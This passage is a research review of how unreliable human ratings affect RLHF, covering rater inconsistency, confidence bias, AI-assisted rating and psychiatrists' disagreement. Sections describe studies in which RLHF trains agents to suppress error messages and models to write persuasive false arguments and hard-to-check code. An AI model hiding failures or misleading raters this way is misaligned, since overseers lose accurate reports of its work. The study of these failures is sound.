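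Whether raters score answers or compare them can also affect which model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons, then used each to select the best of 64 answers. Human raters judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When the raters compared answers directly, selecting with the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, while selecting with the score-trained one raised it by 5.3. When they scored answers separately, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the score-trained one. A developer who uses comparisons for both training and testing could therefore overestimate how much the model has improved.

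### Whether the inconsistency averages out

Unstable ratings would matter less if they were random. Suppose 40% of raters don't care which of two answers is better and choose at random, while the rest prefer the first answer 80% of the time. The first answer then wins 68% of comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, the random choices shrink the gap between the two scores from 1.39 to 0.75 but don't change their order, and where no rater cares, a small gap is correct.

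Random answers distort scores on a fixed scale more, because they pull the average toward the middle. If a fifth of raters pick a number between 0 and 100 at random, a request that everyone else rates 90 will average 82, and one that everyone else rates 10 will average 18.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency in PluriHarms isn't random at all. For this part of their analysis they replace the 15-point test with a ratio, which they calculate for each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

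$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance across as many of their scores chosen at random}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across the whole set of requests. Raters with below-median ratios judged the requests 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the rest, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and their average harm score was −0.65. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio, so a developer couldn't use these traits to screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

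The researchers then simulated small annotation jobs by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests. That figure seems to add up the labels changed by two different filters. Keeping only the more consistent half of the raters changed 17 of the 150 labels, or 11%, and keeping only the less consistent half changed 11 labels. A random half would probably have changed some labels too, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline requests.

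A more basic problem is that the ratio can classify a careful rater as inconsistent. Li and colleagues designed their requests to range from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful rater's scores should vary within a theme. For example, one rater might give five increasingly dangerous requests about self-harm a 90 each, while another gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If both raters use the full scale elsewhere, the ratio treats the first as consistent and the second as inconsistent, and the first is also 40 points harsher on average. Some of the 13.2-point gap may therefore come from raters who react to the topic instead of the specific request, rather than from unstable preferences.

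The reworded requests are better evidence of bias. Two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software averaged 48 and 49. Although 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, the individual shifts cancelled out. The two reactor requests averaged 80 and 65, so the wording shifted the group's average, and more raters would not have removed the difference.

Defenders of current practice can reply that better statistical models could handle this, for example by giving each rater or item its own error rate. They can also argue that variability is informative, since someone who picks an answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it that is reasonable to train on. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences that reflect real considerations, but they object that ratings alone don't show whether a choice varied because the person was weighing two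 values, had no opinion, or reacted to a word. Deliberately varying the wording would help tell these causes apart, and a statistical model could then use the results.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that working conditions could be another source of shared error. If distressing work shifts many annotators' judgments in the same direction, averaging their ratings won't remove the shift. They have not yet tested this hypothesis on real annotators.

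Random errors can also do more damage than standard measures such as accuracy show. Wu reversed a random share of the labels in an Anthropic preference dataset and trained reward models on it. With 10% of labels reversed, a small reward model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, but it ranked 11% of test pairs differently. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps between answers changed 40% of its rankings, compared with 23% for the 30% with the largest gaps. Raters are probably least stable on close calls, though not so unstable that they would reverse every one.

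Inattention is a simpler explanation for many of these results. It fits the score of 47 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt, and it could also explain the result for "Hello". Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and vary with content and wording, which suggests that carelessness doesn't explain all of them. But a single erratic score looks the same whether the rater had no opinion or wasn't reading. The difference matters for the remedy, because paying for more careful work won't give raters an opinion they don't have.

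People can rate much more consistently when the task is well defined. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two texts and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. They gave exactly the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning. Group averages can be even more consistent. For *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 30 new people repeated 30 probability judgments, and another 30 repeated them with slightly different wording. Their average ratings correlated with the originals at 0.98 and 0.97, respectively. Neither task involved judgments about what people value, so these results support relying on ratings more for clear questions than for contested ones.

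### Checking for consistency, and what it costs

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building consistency checks into annotation, at one of three levels:

| Level | What annotators do | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Judge 5–8% of their items again, with at least 20 others in between | 5–10% |
| Targeted | Also judge reworded versions of 10–15% of items | 15–25% |
| Research | Repeat 20–30% of items after one or two weeks, judge both wordings of some, and explain their reasoning in interviews | 50% or more |

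Repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each would add $250 to a $5,000 bill. Each annotator needs at least 15 to 20 repeated items for a reliable estimate. Rewording can be cheaper than the table suggests if different annotators see different versions, because nobody does extra ratings. But someone still has to write versions that differ only in wording, which is hard, as the reactor example shows. With separate groups, researchers also can't tell which annotators would change their answers.

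A developer could use the results to exclude some ratings, give them less weight, or rewrite troublesome questions. Letting annotators answer "unsure" would prevent some non-attitudes from being recorded as preferences. After its repeat test, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only "much better" judgments for its reward model, which left 291 of the 821 usable comparisons. The model correctly predicted 73% of the clear preferences of people whose ratings it had not trained on, about the rate at which participants repeated their own.

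As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, no one has yet shown that this kind of filtering produces a better reward model. It could remove noise, but it could also remove hard cases or raters who make fine distinctions. Consistent ratings can also be invalid, since a rater who misreads the question the same way every time will pass every repeat test.

Asking people to rate the same answer twice is easiest in controlled studies and paid annotation programmes, where the organisers decide what each person sees. In a live product, a developer would have to show the user an old answer and ask for a new rating. A changed rating would also be harder to interpret, because the user may have good reason to change it after acting on the answer, for example by cooking a suggested recipe.

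## Mistakes raters make when judging answers

A rater can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. One of the seven assumptions is that raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers can test this only where they have the right answer from another source, such as an answer key or experts with plenty of time.

Raters can misjudge an answer because a confident tone sways them, because they may not see everything the model did, or because the work may be too hard for them to check. Better instructions might make a rater less trusting of a confident tone, but they can't reveal a step that the rater never saw.

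### Confident answers hide errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested how style affects raters. They told language models to write either authoritatively or hesitantly, and in either complex or simple language. Crowdworkers saw the answers but not these instructions. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked specific errors such as false statements, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

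The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall and missed more of them in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because hesitant answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers reported more. The researchers also found fewer errors in complex answers, while the crowdworkers reported about as many as in other answers.

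Quality scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). That alone doesn't show bias, since a better answer may deserve a more confident tone. The comparison with the researchers' own labels is stronger evidence, though they concede that their labels are not entirely free of bias.

Raters still misjudge answers when asked about each kind of error separately. In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, although the answers were no less true. They seem to have formed an overall impression and then judged the details to match. Refusing to answer counted far more in their overall scores than getting facts wrong.

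A reward model trained on such scores could learn to reward confidence. Llama 2, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality score. This is weak evidence, because the models differed in many other ways. Raters also tend to like answers that agree with them, and training can magnify this bias.

People respond to more than the quality of an answer. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' ratings reflected their expectations of a model more than its performance. One possible remedy is to adjust the Bradley-Terry model for how well each annotator can judge an answer. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* tested this and found that the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy. But the developer needs a good estimate of what each annotator knows.

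### Raters who can't see what happened

When a chatbot searches the web or runs commands on a computer, the user often sees only part of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) examines what RLHF rewards in this situation.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" gives the example of an agent that has to install CUDA, a software package for graphics processors, while the rater sees only a log. The agent can skip the installation, try it and let any errors appear in the log, or try it with a command that discards error messages. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discards errors. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

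Suppose the installation works half the time. The rater values a success at 10, a skipped installation at 0, a failure with a visible error at −2, and a failure with a hidden error at −6, because a hidden error is harder to repair. The rater thinks only one blank log in ten comes from a hidden failure, so they value a blank log at −0.6.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
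|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |
| Tries it and shows errors | 4 | 4 |
| Tries it and hides errors | 2 | 4.7 |

RLHF would therefore train the agent to hide its errors, even though nobody wanted this and the rater judged each log sensibly. The agent scores higher by showing errors only if the rater suspects that more than a third of blank logs hide a failure.

The general rule is that RLHF maximises how good the work looks:

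$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

Here $s$ is the sequence of events that happened, $o(s)$ is what the rater saw of it, and $G$ is the true value of a sequence. $B$ is the probability the rater assigns to each sequence $s'$ that could have produced what they saw. The same applies to Direct Preference Optimization, because it learns from the same judgments.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best to raters is not the best one, it must differ from the best policy in at least one of two ways. It makes raters overestimate its work more (deceptive inflation), or it sacrifices real value to stop raters from underestimating its work (overjustification). A PhD student overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting on the details of last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week. An agent overjustifies by printing long logs that the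 user doesn't want, because a suspicious rater would otherwise assume it had done nothing.

A developer who knows what raters see and believe can correct for their mistakes. In four simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a corrected version found it in three, once by luck. The corrected method failed on a variant of the CUDA example. Successful installations look identical to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the developer could not learn how much the rater minds the suppression from any number of ratings. The developer would have to show the rater more of the agent's work.

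Text alone can be poor evidence of how an agent did a task. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read agents' responses and judged whether the agents had actually followed their instructions. Their majority vote correctly identified none of the 15 compliant responses. The study was small, and its author made the task difficult on purpose, so the result is weak evidence of how often raters fail in ordinary work.

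Raters can also see everything an agent did and still misjudge what it can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who sees a clip of the car driving perfectly along the cliff may prefer it because the short road saves time. If the trained car drives less well than the one in the clip, learning from this preference could lead it to take the cliff road and fall off.

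In a simpler version, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one leads to a second decision that earns 10 if the agent chooses well and loses 10 if it chooses badly. The risky action is worth −2 on average if the agent will choose well 40% of the time, and 4 if it will choose well 70% of the time. The right preference therefore depends on how good the agent will be after training, which the rater has to guess.

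Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the loss in a simplified setting, where raters compare single actions without noise and hold a wrong belief about only one of them. If the belief is wrong by $\delta$, the trained policy's expected return falls short of the best achievable by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is at most ten times the error. In their study with human participants, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. Telling raters how capable the agent is might therefore help, though developers don't know exactly how well it will perform after training either. The problem matters more for agents that act over many steps than for a chatbot that gives a single answer.

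### When the work is too hard to check

Sometimes raters have all the relevant information but not the time or skill to use it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how RLHF affects such raters' judgments. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts.

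The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models in turn. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people checking programs mostly write simple tests.

| Task | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
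|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judged arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the share of answers that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely rose. In the first case, raters' judgments were less accurate than chance.

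After training, the reading model produced more believable made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One such program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the results.

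*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would produce such persuasive errors. It found that the training code cut the reading passages so short that about 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

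Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had stayed at around 50%. When they used the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that the missing text mattered most. The original team replied that limited information is realistic, since human judges often work without the full text.

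The critique didn't repeat the human part of the study. It also didn't retrain the programming model, for which the code cut off roughly a third of the problems. The error rates are therefore still good evidence that people in a hurry accept well-argued wrong answers, but weaker evidence that RLHF leads to such answers when the model and the reward model have the information they need.

Raters now often judge models that are better at the task than they are. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared more than 420 online participants with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on the same questions. The table shows how often the participants' majority answer and the model's answer were right.

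| Task | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Checking facts with a search engine | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| Questions about long passages | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Spotting sabotage by an AI agent | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Spotting deception in a game (Hidden Agenda) | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| All eight tasks | 49.9% | 68.9% |

Individual participants were right 43.5% of the time, and taking the majority answer improved on this only a little. The participants were members of the public, and specialists would have done better on the science questions. But models much stronger than GPT-5-mini are now available, so the gap between ordinary raters and the models they judge has probably grown.

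Untrained raters can miss things a specialist would notice, even when a task seems to need no special knowledge. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or seeking advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The replies written as a friend endorsed the poster's view of events more often than those written as a therapist, for example by agreeing about who was to blame.

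The 94 US adults who rated a sample of 90 replies found the two roles about equally helpful, giving the friend's replies an average of 2.87 out of 4 and the therapist's 2.78. A developer who looked only at these ratings wouldn't notice the difference between the roles. When asked directly about endorsement, the adults identified by majority vote only 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both identified.

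The higher ratings aren't necessarily mistaken. A person who has been treated badly may deserve agreement, and Chi and colleagues didn't measure how the replies affected anyone. The trained raters agreed only moderately with each other about endorsement (kappa 0.40), so even qualified judges may not supply a single right answer. The average untrained rating agreed with the average trained rating about as well (0.41), though averaging makes that agreement look stronger.

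### Estimating how many labels are wrong

*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that some examples from a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences had plainly wrong labels. In one example, a user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other activities. The annotator chose an answer that kept talking about board games over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking.

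Plain mistakes made up only 2% of the cases on which the researchers' own annotators disagreed. Most of the other disagreements involved different standards or matters of taste. But the 2% figure doesn't show that mistakes are rare in the whole dataset, because people checking a plain mistake would usually agree about it. When both answers were bad, often because they were harmful or false, annotators still had to choose one, and a "both are bad" option would have helped.

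A much higher estimate puts the share of wrong labels in this dataset at about a quarter. It counts a label as suspect when most of a committee of reward models disagree with it. This can reveal mistakes, and Yeh and colleagues report that models trained on data cleaned this way performed much better. But the reward models were also trained on preference data, so they may share its biases and flag a label because the rater noticed something unusual. The figure therefore measures how often reward models disagree with raters, who may be right in some of those cases.

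### Giving raters help from AI

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes showing raters AI-written critiques that point out flaws in answers they can't check on their own. It also warns that raters might defer to a persuasive explanation.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters checked factual claims. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than raters with no help. Showing raters only search results, or a debate about the claim, had no effect on their accuracy whether the AI was right or wrong, possibly because they ignored what they were shown.

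Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain that could have been due to chance.

The largest test so far found that help made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including possible lies and unsafe plans. Without help, the majority answer of three raters was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The scores were close partly because the researchers chose tasks that were difficult for AI models.

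The raters and Sonnet often failed on different items, so choosing the right answer whenever either gave it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. But when raters saw three possible answers from the AI, the share of items they got right among those Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their overall accuracy barely changed, because they did better on the items Sonnet got right. Helping raters by splitting each task into smaller questions produced a similar fall.

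Raters often chose a wrong answer even when the AI also suggested the right one. On lie-detection items where the AI's top choice was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time. The wrong answers may have been more convincing. Raters weren't simply deferring to the AI's ranking, because they didn't know which answer it favoured.

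These comparisons between conditions were not a controlled test of cause and effect, so differences between raters could explain part of the fall. The fall still fits the fact-checking results. *READY or Not* (2026) also cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether helping raters works. If raters correct fewer of an AI's errors, their feedback is more likely to reward those errors. Shi and colleagues suggest showing raters evidence without a verdict, or asking for their own judgment before they see the AI's. They also tried using confidence and other signals to choose between the rater's judgment and the AI's on each item, with both aided and unaided raters. On average, this did slightly worse than always using whichever of the two was better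 overall.

### Correcting the examples instead of the policy

Developers can also change what they do with unreliable judgments. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used small language models and hurried people as unreliable raters. Further training with Direct Preference Optimization brought little or no improvement when both the example answers and the comparisons were unreliable.

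A weak penalty for moving away from the starting model let the policy learn the raters' mistakes, while a strong penalty kept the policy from moving far enough to correct the errors it had picked up from the example answers.

Ye and colleagues instead used the comparisons to correct the examples:

1. Split the example answers into two halves and train a model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the other half.
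3. Ask raters to compare each new answer with the old one, and replace the old one if they prefer the new one, up to a limit for each round.
4. Train a fresh model on the revised examples, then repeat.

When raters' comparisons are used to decide which training examples to replace, a mistaken comparison puts one bad example in the dataset. The next model is trained afresh, so it doesn't inherit the previous model's errors. This method worked better than Direct Preference Optimization for mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. Replacing examples without asking raters made the model worse, so even unreliable judgments were useful.

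It also did better in a trial where people had a minute or two to write an answer and up to a minute to compare two. One person had explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest, and a rater replaced this with the model's correct explanation. But the comparisons seem to have been fairly easy even in a hurry, so the trial didn't test people on work that was beyond them. The researchers also didn't test RLHF with a separate reward model.

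### What checks an AI grader

The quality scores in that trial came from GPT-4o, not people. AI graders are much cheaper than human raters and often match the average human verdict well. For *Pander Score* (2026), 99 people judged how much credence AI answers gave to a claim. An AI grader's scores correlated at about 0.72 with the group's average, compared with 0.51 for a single person's. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's scores for AI behaviour in 50 scenarios correlated at 0.84 with the average human score.

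These results show that an AI grader can replace a panel of raters, but not that the panel was right. If people overlook factual errors in confident answers, a grader that matches them perfectly will overlook the same errors. Graders can also add biases. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, an AI grader gave higher average scores than people did, both to GPT models' work (3.85 versus 3.52) and to Claude models' work (3.56 versus 3.40).

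Comparing graders with specialists is a better test when the specialists agree. Two AI graders agreed with the average of Chi and colleagues' trained raters on whether a reply endorsed the user's view, with kappas of 0.63 and 0.65, well above the untrained raters' 0.41. But this comparison covers only about 60 replies, and the two specialists often disagreed about endorsement.

A second AI is a less effective check than its accuracy suggests, because AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Sonnet's errors correlated at 0.60 with those of Google's Gemini, while people's errors correlated at 0.41 with a model's. People who were no more accurate than the second model could therefore catch more of the first model's errors.

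Tasks with reliable answer keys avoid these problems because developers can see exactly which errors a grader misses, but few such tasks are still hard enough to be informative. Shi and colleagues considered more than forty datasets and kept eight. They rejected many of the others because AI models already scored close to the maximum or because the answer key came from an unvalidated AI grader.

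## Why experts disagree and what pooling their answers loses

When ordinary raters can't judge an answer, developers can hire specialists. This solves the problem if the specialists agree, or if their disagreements are random errors that cancel out. Mental health care is a hard case for both conditions, because a bad reply to someone in crisis could contribute to a death and no laboratory test can show which reply was best.

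### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. The messages described problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and heavy drinking, at three levels of severity and three of directness. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote 90 answers each. The psychiatrists scored every answer on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), using a rubric that described each score in words. After practising together for 90 minutes and discussing their differences, they rated alone, without knowing which model had written which answer.

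Researchers conventionally call an ICC below 0.40 poor. For a single rater, all eight factors fell below that line:

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha | Average score from A / B / C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82 / 3.54 / 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33 / 3.96 / 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32 / 3.94 / 4.73 |
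| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 4.28 / 3.78 / 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19 / 3.65 / 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 4.42 / 3.76 / 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 4.20 / 3.73 / 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94 / 3.72 / 3.54 |

If the answers are all about equally good, the ICC will be low even when raters give similar scores. Most averages here are near 4, which suggests that this played some part. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so the study can't separate a psychiatrist's own inconsistency from lasting differences between psychiatrists.

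Alpha is negative for boundaries, the factor that covers how clearly an answer explains the AI's limits and when to see a professional. Alpha falls below zero when raters' scores for the same answer differ more, on average, than two scores drawn at random from the whole pool. This can happen without raters ranking the answers in opposite orders, if one simply scores higher than another. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, alpha is about −1, although neither has ranked any answer above any other. Similarly, psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 to which psychiatrist A gave a 4.

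A constant gap in strictness between raters would distort a safety benchmark that uses these scores, but it matters less for RLHF, because a strict rater can still say which of two answers is better. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that removing the differences in strictness would raise the ICC for boundaries from 0.09 to perhaps 0.25 or 0.3, which is much higher but still poor.

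Jafari and colleagues report the widest disagreement on suicide and self-harm, though in their figures disagreement was marginally higher for answers about hallucinations. They measured disagreement as the average distance of an answer's scores from their mean. This was 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the lowest. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is unlikely to be chance, but it is only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The six most disputed answers all concerned suicide or self-harm, which is a stronger sign of trouble.

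### Three outlooks, or three readings of a rubric

In interviews after the rating, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt someone and passed most answers that contained nothing harmful. Psychiatrist B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a cold answer might make a person close the chat and never seek help. Psychiatrist C wanted answers to allow for the user's culture and circumstances and to be open about the AI's limits. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are legitimate clinical philosophies, and that more training or discussion could reconcile them only by making someone give theirs up.

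The differences were systematic, with A giving a higher score than C in 52% of cases and a lower one in only 15%. But the rubric may explain the largest gap better than clinical philosophy does. To earn a 4 on boundaries, an answer needed a clear statement of the AI's role. C gave high scores only to answers that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, which is close to what the rubric required. A asked only that an answer suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. The rubric also had no score for an answer that lacked a disclaimer but didn't overstep, because its description of a 2 combined both faults.

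It would have been clearer to ask separately whether an answer contains a disclaimer, which anyone can check, and whether it should contain one. The second question involves a real dispute about values, since a disclaimer may prevent over-reliance but may also drive away someone who has nowhere else to turn.

The harm scores fit the three outlooks less neatly than Jafari and colleagues suggest. A 5 in their rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C, who gave the highest scores, rated the answers safer than the other two psychiatrists did. Jafari and colleagues take those scores as a sign that C saw the most danger. C seems to have found the answers harmless but inadequate, while A, who put safety first, saw more danger in them.

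The interviews are also weaker evidence than they look, because people can explain choices they never made, as Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed. The study had only one psychiatrist for each of the three outlooks, so we can't tell whether the outlooks are schools of thought or individual views.

### Whether more raters would help

Jafari and colleagues argue that neither averaging nor a larger panel could resolve the disagreement. The effect of a larger panel on reliability follows from the ICC for one rater:

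$$\text{ICC}_n = \frac{n \cdot \text{ICC}_1}{1 + (n-1)\,\text{ICC}_1}$$

Here $\text{ICC}_1$ is the reliability of one rater and $\text{ICC}_n$ that of the average of $n$ raters. Reaching an $\text{ICC}_n$ of 0.8 would take about ten psychiatrists for active listening and 42 for boundaries. These estimates are right only if new panel members would differ from one another as much as these three do, and three people are weak evidence of that. If C is unusual, a smaller panel would be enough.

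In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), a larger panel of 15 counselling experts rated 18 simulated sessions in Japanese, in which one AI model played the counsellor and another the client. On four of the five scales, the ICC for one expert was between 0.20 and 0.26, about as low as for the psychiatrists. The ICC for the average of the whole panel was much higher, between 0.79 and 0.84. Only eight to ten experts rated each session, however, so the averages in the study were probably somewhat less reliable, at around 0.7 to 0.75.

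More raters can therefore produce a stable average even when any two of them often disagree, but that average can misrepresent what the raters saw. If psychiatrist A gives an answer a 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it a 2, the average is 3. The rubric defines a 3 as a partial disclaimer with slightly pushy advice, which neither psychiatrist saw in the answer.

Whether the loss from pooling matters depends on how a developer uses the experts' answers. A developer can use a large panel's average to estimate how psychiatrists as a profession would rate an answer, but when the question is whether a user should see a disclaimer, the average may be a compromise that no one on the panel supports.

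### What experts agree on

Experts agree much more on some questions than on others. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender et al., 2026), ten physicians marked AI answers to questions from flashcards that German medical students use. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025), three communication experts answered 21 questions about text conversations in which one party offers another emotional support. In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan et al., 2025), physicians judged doctors' and AI models' answers to real patients' questions.

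| Study | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Philipp and colleagues | 0.61 (is the answer correct?) | 0.21 (how hard is the question?) |
| Kumar and colleagues | 0.77 (does the reply give practical advice?) | 0.28 (is the reply easy to understand?) |
| Bologna and colleagues | 0.90 (is this sentence correct?) | 0.24 (does the answer mention the risks?) |
| Kiuchi and colleagues | 0.26 (the best of five scales) | 0.03 (does the counsellor respond well to reluctance to change?) |

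The studies use different statistics, so the rows are not directly comparable. Bologna and colleagues used a version of kappa that assumes raters would pick every label equally often by chance. This version gives higher values than Cohen's kappa when most answers receive the same label.

Experts agree most when the question has a checkable answer. The German physicians judged the same material in both tasks, so the difference in agreement between 0.61 and 0.21 comes from the question rather than the people. They reached this agreement on correctness without joint training. Unlike the psychiatrists, they could see the flashcard's own answer and could abstain when a question was outside their expertise. On the hardest questions the typical physician abstained about 14% of the time, and abstentions did not count as disagreement. The study therefore shows that experts can apply an existing answer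 key consistently, which is easier than agreeing where no key exists.

Narrow questions also improve agreement, if raters can answer them from what is in front of them. Kumar and colleagues found high agreement on visible behaviour, such as asking questions or giving advice, but much lower agreement on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29). The low figure for easy-to-understand replies may be a statistical effect, since kappa is often low when nearly every item deserves the same label.

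Bologna and colleagues directly tested narrower judgments by having the same physicians rate some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time. Agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.90 for sentences. Agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, because a sentence that looks irrelevant alone may be useful in context. Agreement about risks stayed low either way. To judge risks, physicians had to notice what an answer left out, which they couldn't see from a single sentence. Rating sentences took almost twice as long, though rating three per answer gave nearly the same results as rating six.

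The evidence that shared guidelines reduce disagreement is mixed. The psychiatrists disagreed despite having a detailed rubric, and they disagreed least about ADHD, where Jafari and colleagues consider the guidelines less prescriptive. Much longer training may do more, but Kiuchi and colleagues note that agreement on some scales was only fair even in studies that gave coders of motivational interviewing, a counselling method, about 40 hours of instruction.

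Missing context makes agreement harder. As one psychiatrist told Jafari and colleagues, "I might imagine a different person than you do." In the counselling study, the simulated clients showed little reluctance to change, so the experts had almost nothing to judge on the scale with an ICC of 0.03. A bigger panel raised that ICC only to 0.30. But full context does not guarantee agreement. Jafari and colleagues cite trials in which psychiatrists diagnosed real patients with kappas from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the disorder.

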